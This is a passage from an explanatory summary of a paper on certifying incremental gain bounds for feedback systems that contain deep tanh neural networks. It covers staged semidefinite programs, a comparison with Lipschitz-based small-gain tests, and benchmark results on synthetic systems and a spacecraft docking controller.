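and let $a$ be the difference between two states and $c$ the resulting difference in $-\tanh(x_t)$. From the Lipschitz constant alone we know only that $|c| \le |a|$, which allows $c = a$ and a difference that grows by 50% per step. In fact $c$ always lies between $-a$ and 0, so $c\,(c + a) \le 0$, and

$$(0.5a + c)^2 = 0.25a^2 + c\,(c + a) \le 0.25a^2.$$

The difference at least halves at every step.

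The paper generalises this idea. Instead of a Lipschitz constant, it describes the network by a quadratic inequality between the input difference $a$ and the output difference $c$, now both vectors:

$$a^\top Y_1 a + 2\,a^\top Y_3\,c + c^\top Y_2\,c \le 0.$$

A Lipschitz bound $L$ is the special case $Y_1 = -I$, $Y_2 = I/L^2$ and $Y_3 = 0$. With $Y_3$ free, the inequality can express whether the network acts in the same direction as the state or the opposite direction. If the solver could choose all three matrices and all the multipliers at once, splitting the problem this way would lose nothing compared with the full program.

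The method chooses its variables in stages to keep the problem small. A fast Lipschitz algorithm first fixes the multipliers of every layer except the last. A recursion then eliminates those layers one by one, which leaves matrices no larger than the second-to-last layer. A semidefinite program chooses the last layer's multipliers, $Y_2$, $Y_3$ and the storage function. If it finds no certificate, another program adjusts $Y_1$ and the procedure starts again, for at most ten rounds in the experiments. A failure after ten rounds doesn't show that the gain is larger than the value under test.

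The experiments used two synthetic systems, with one and five states, each in a loop with a network of 50 neurons per layer. For 5,000 layers and the one-state system, the full matrix would have 250,004 rows. The reduced condition needs 104 and the small-gain test 54. The table shows the bounds on the incremental gain, with the best Lipschitz algorithm for each entry:

| System | Layers | Full program | Reduced condition | Small-gain test |
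|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 20 | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 |
| One state | 100 | out of memory | 6.49 | 7.35 |
| One state | 5,000 | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five states | 20 | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| Five states | 100 | out of memory | 7.98 | 9.72 |
| Five states | 5,000 | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |

On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, the full program failed at 80 layers and above. Up to 60 layers, where a comparison is possible, the reduced condition's bound stayed within 3% of the full program's, while the small-gain test's bound was 11% to 32% higher.

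The best Lipschitz algorithm up to 100 layers was EP-LipSDP, which rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem with the same optimum and needs less memory. At 5,000 layers it also ran out of memory, and ECLipsE took more than an hour. The bounds listed for that depth come from a variant of ECLipsE-Fast and are probably looser, but there is no full program to compare them with.

In the third test, one spacecraft docks with another. A tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons corrects a standard linear controller, and the strength of each thruster may be off by 5%. The full program bounds the incremental gain from thrust disturbances to position and velocity at 1.15, the reduced condition at 1.23 and the small-gain test at 1.79. None of the three experiments includes a search for the largest actual gain, so they compare the methods with one another but do not show how close any bound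 is to that gain.

The reduced condition would save nothing for the networks that Hamelbeck and Schiffer studied, because each update has only one layer of activations. It would help with recurrent networks whose updates pass through many layers, but it can at best match the full program with diagonal multipliers. It therefore makes larger networks tractable without describing the activations more tightly.
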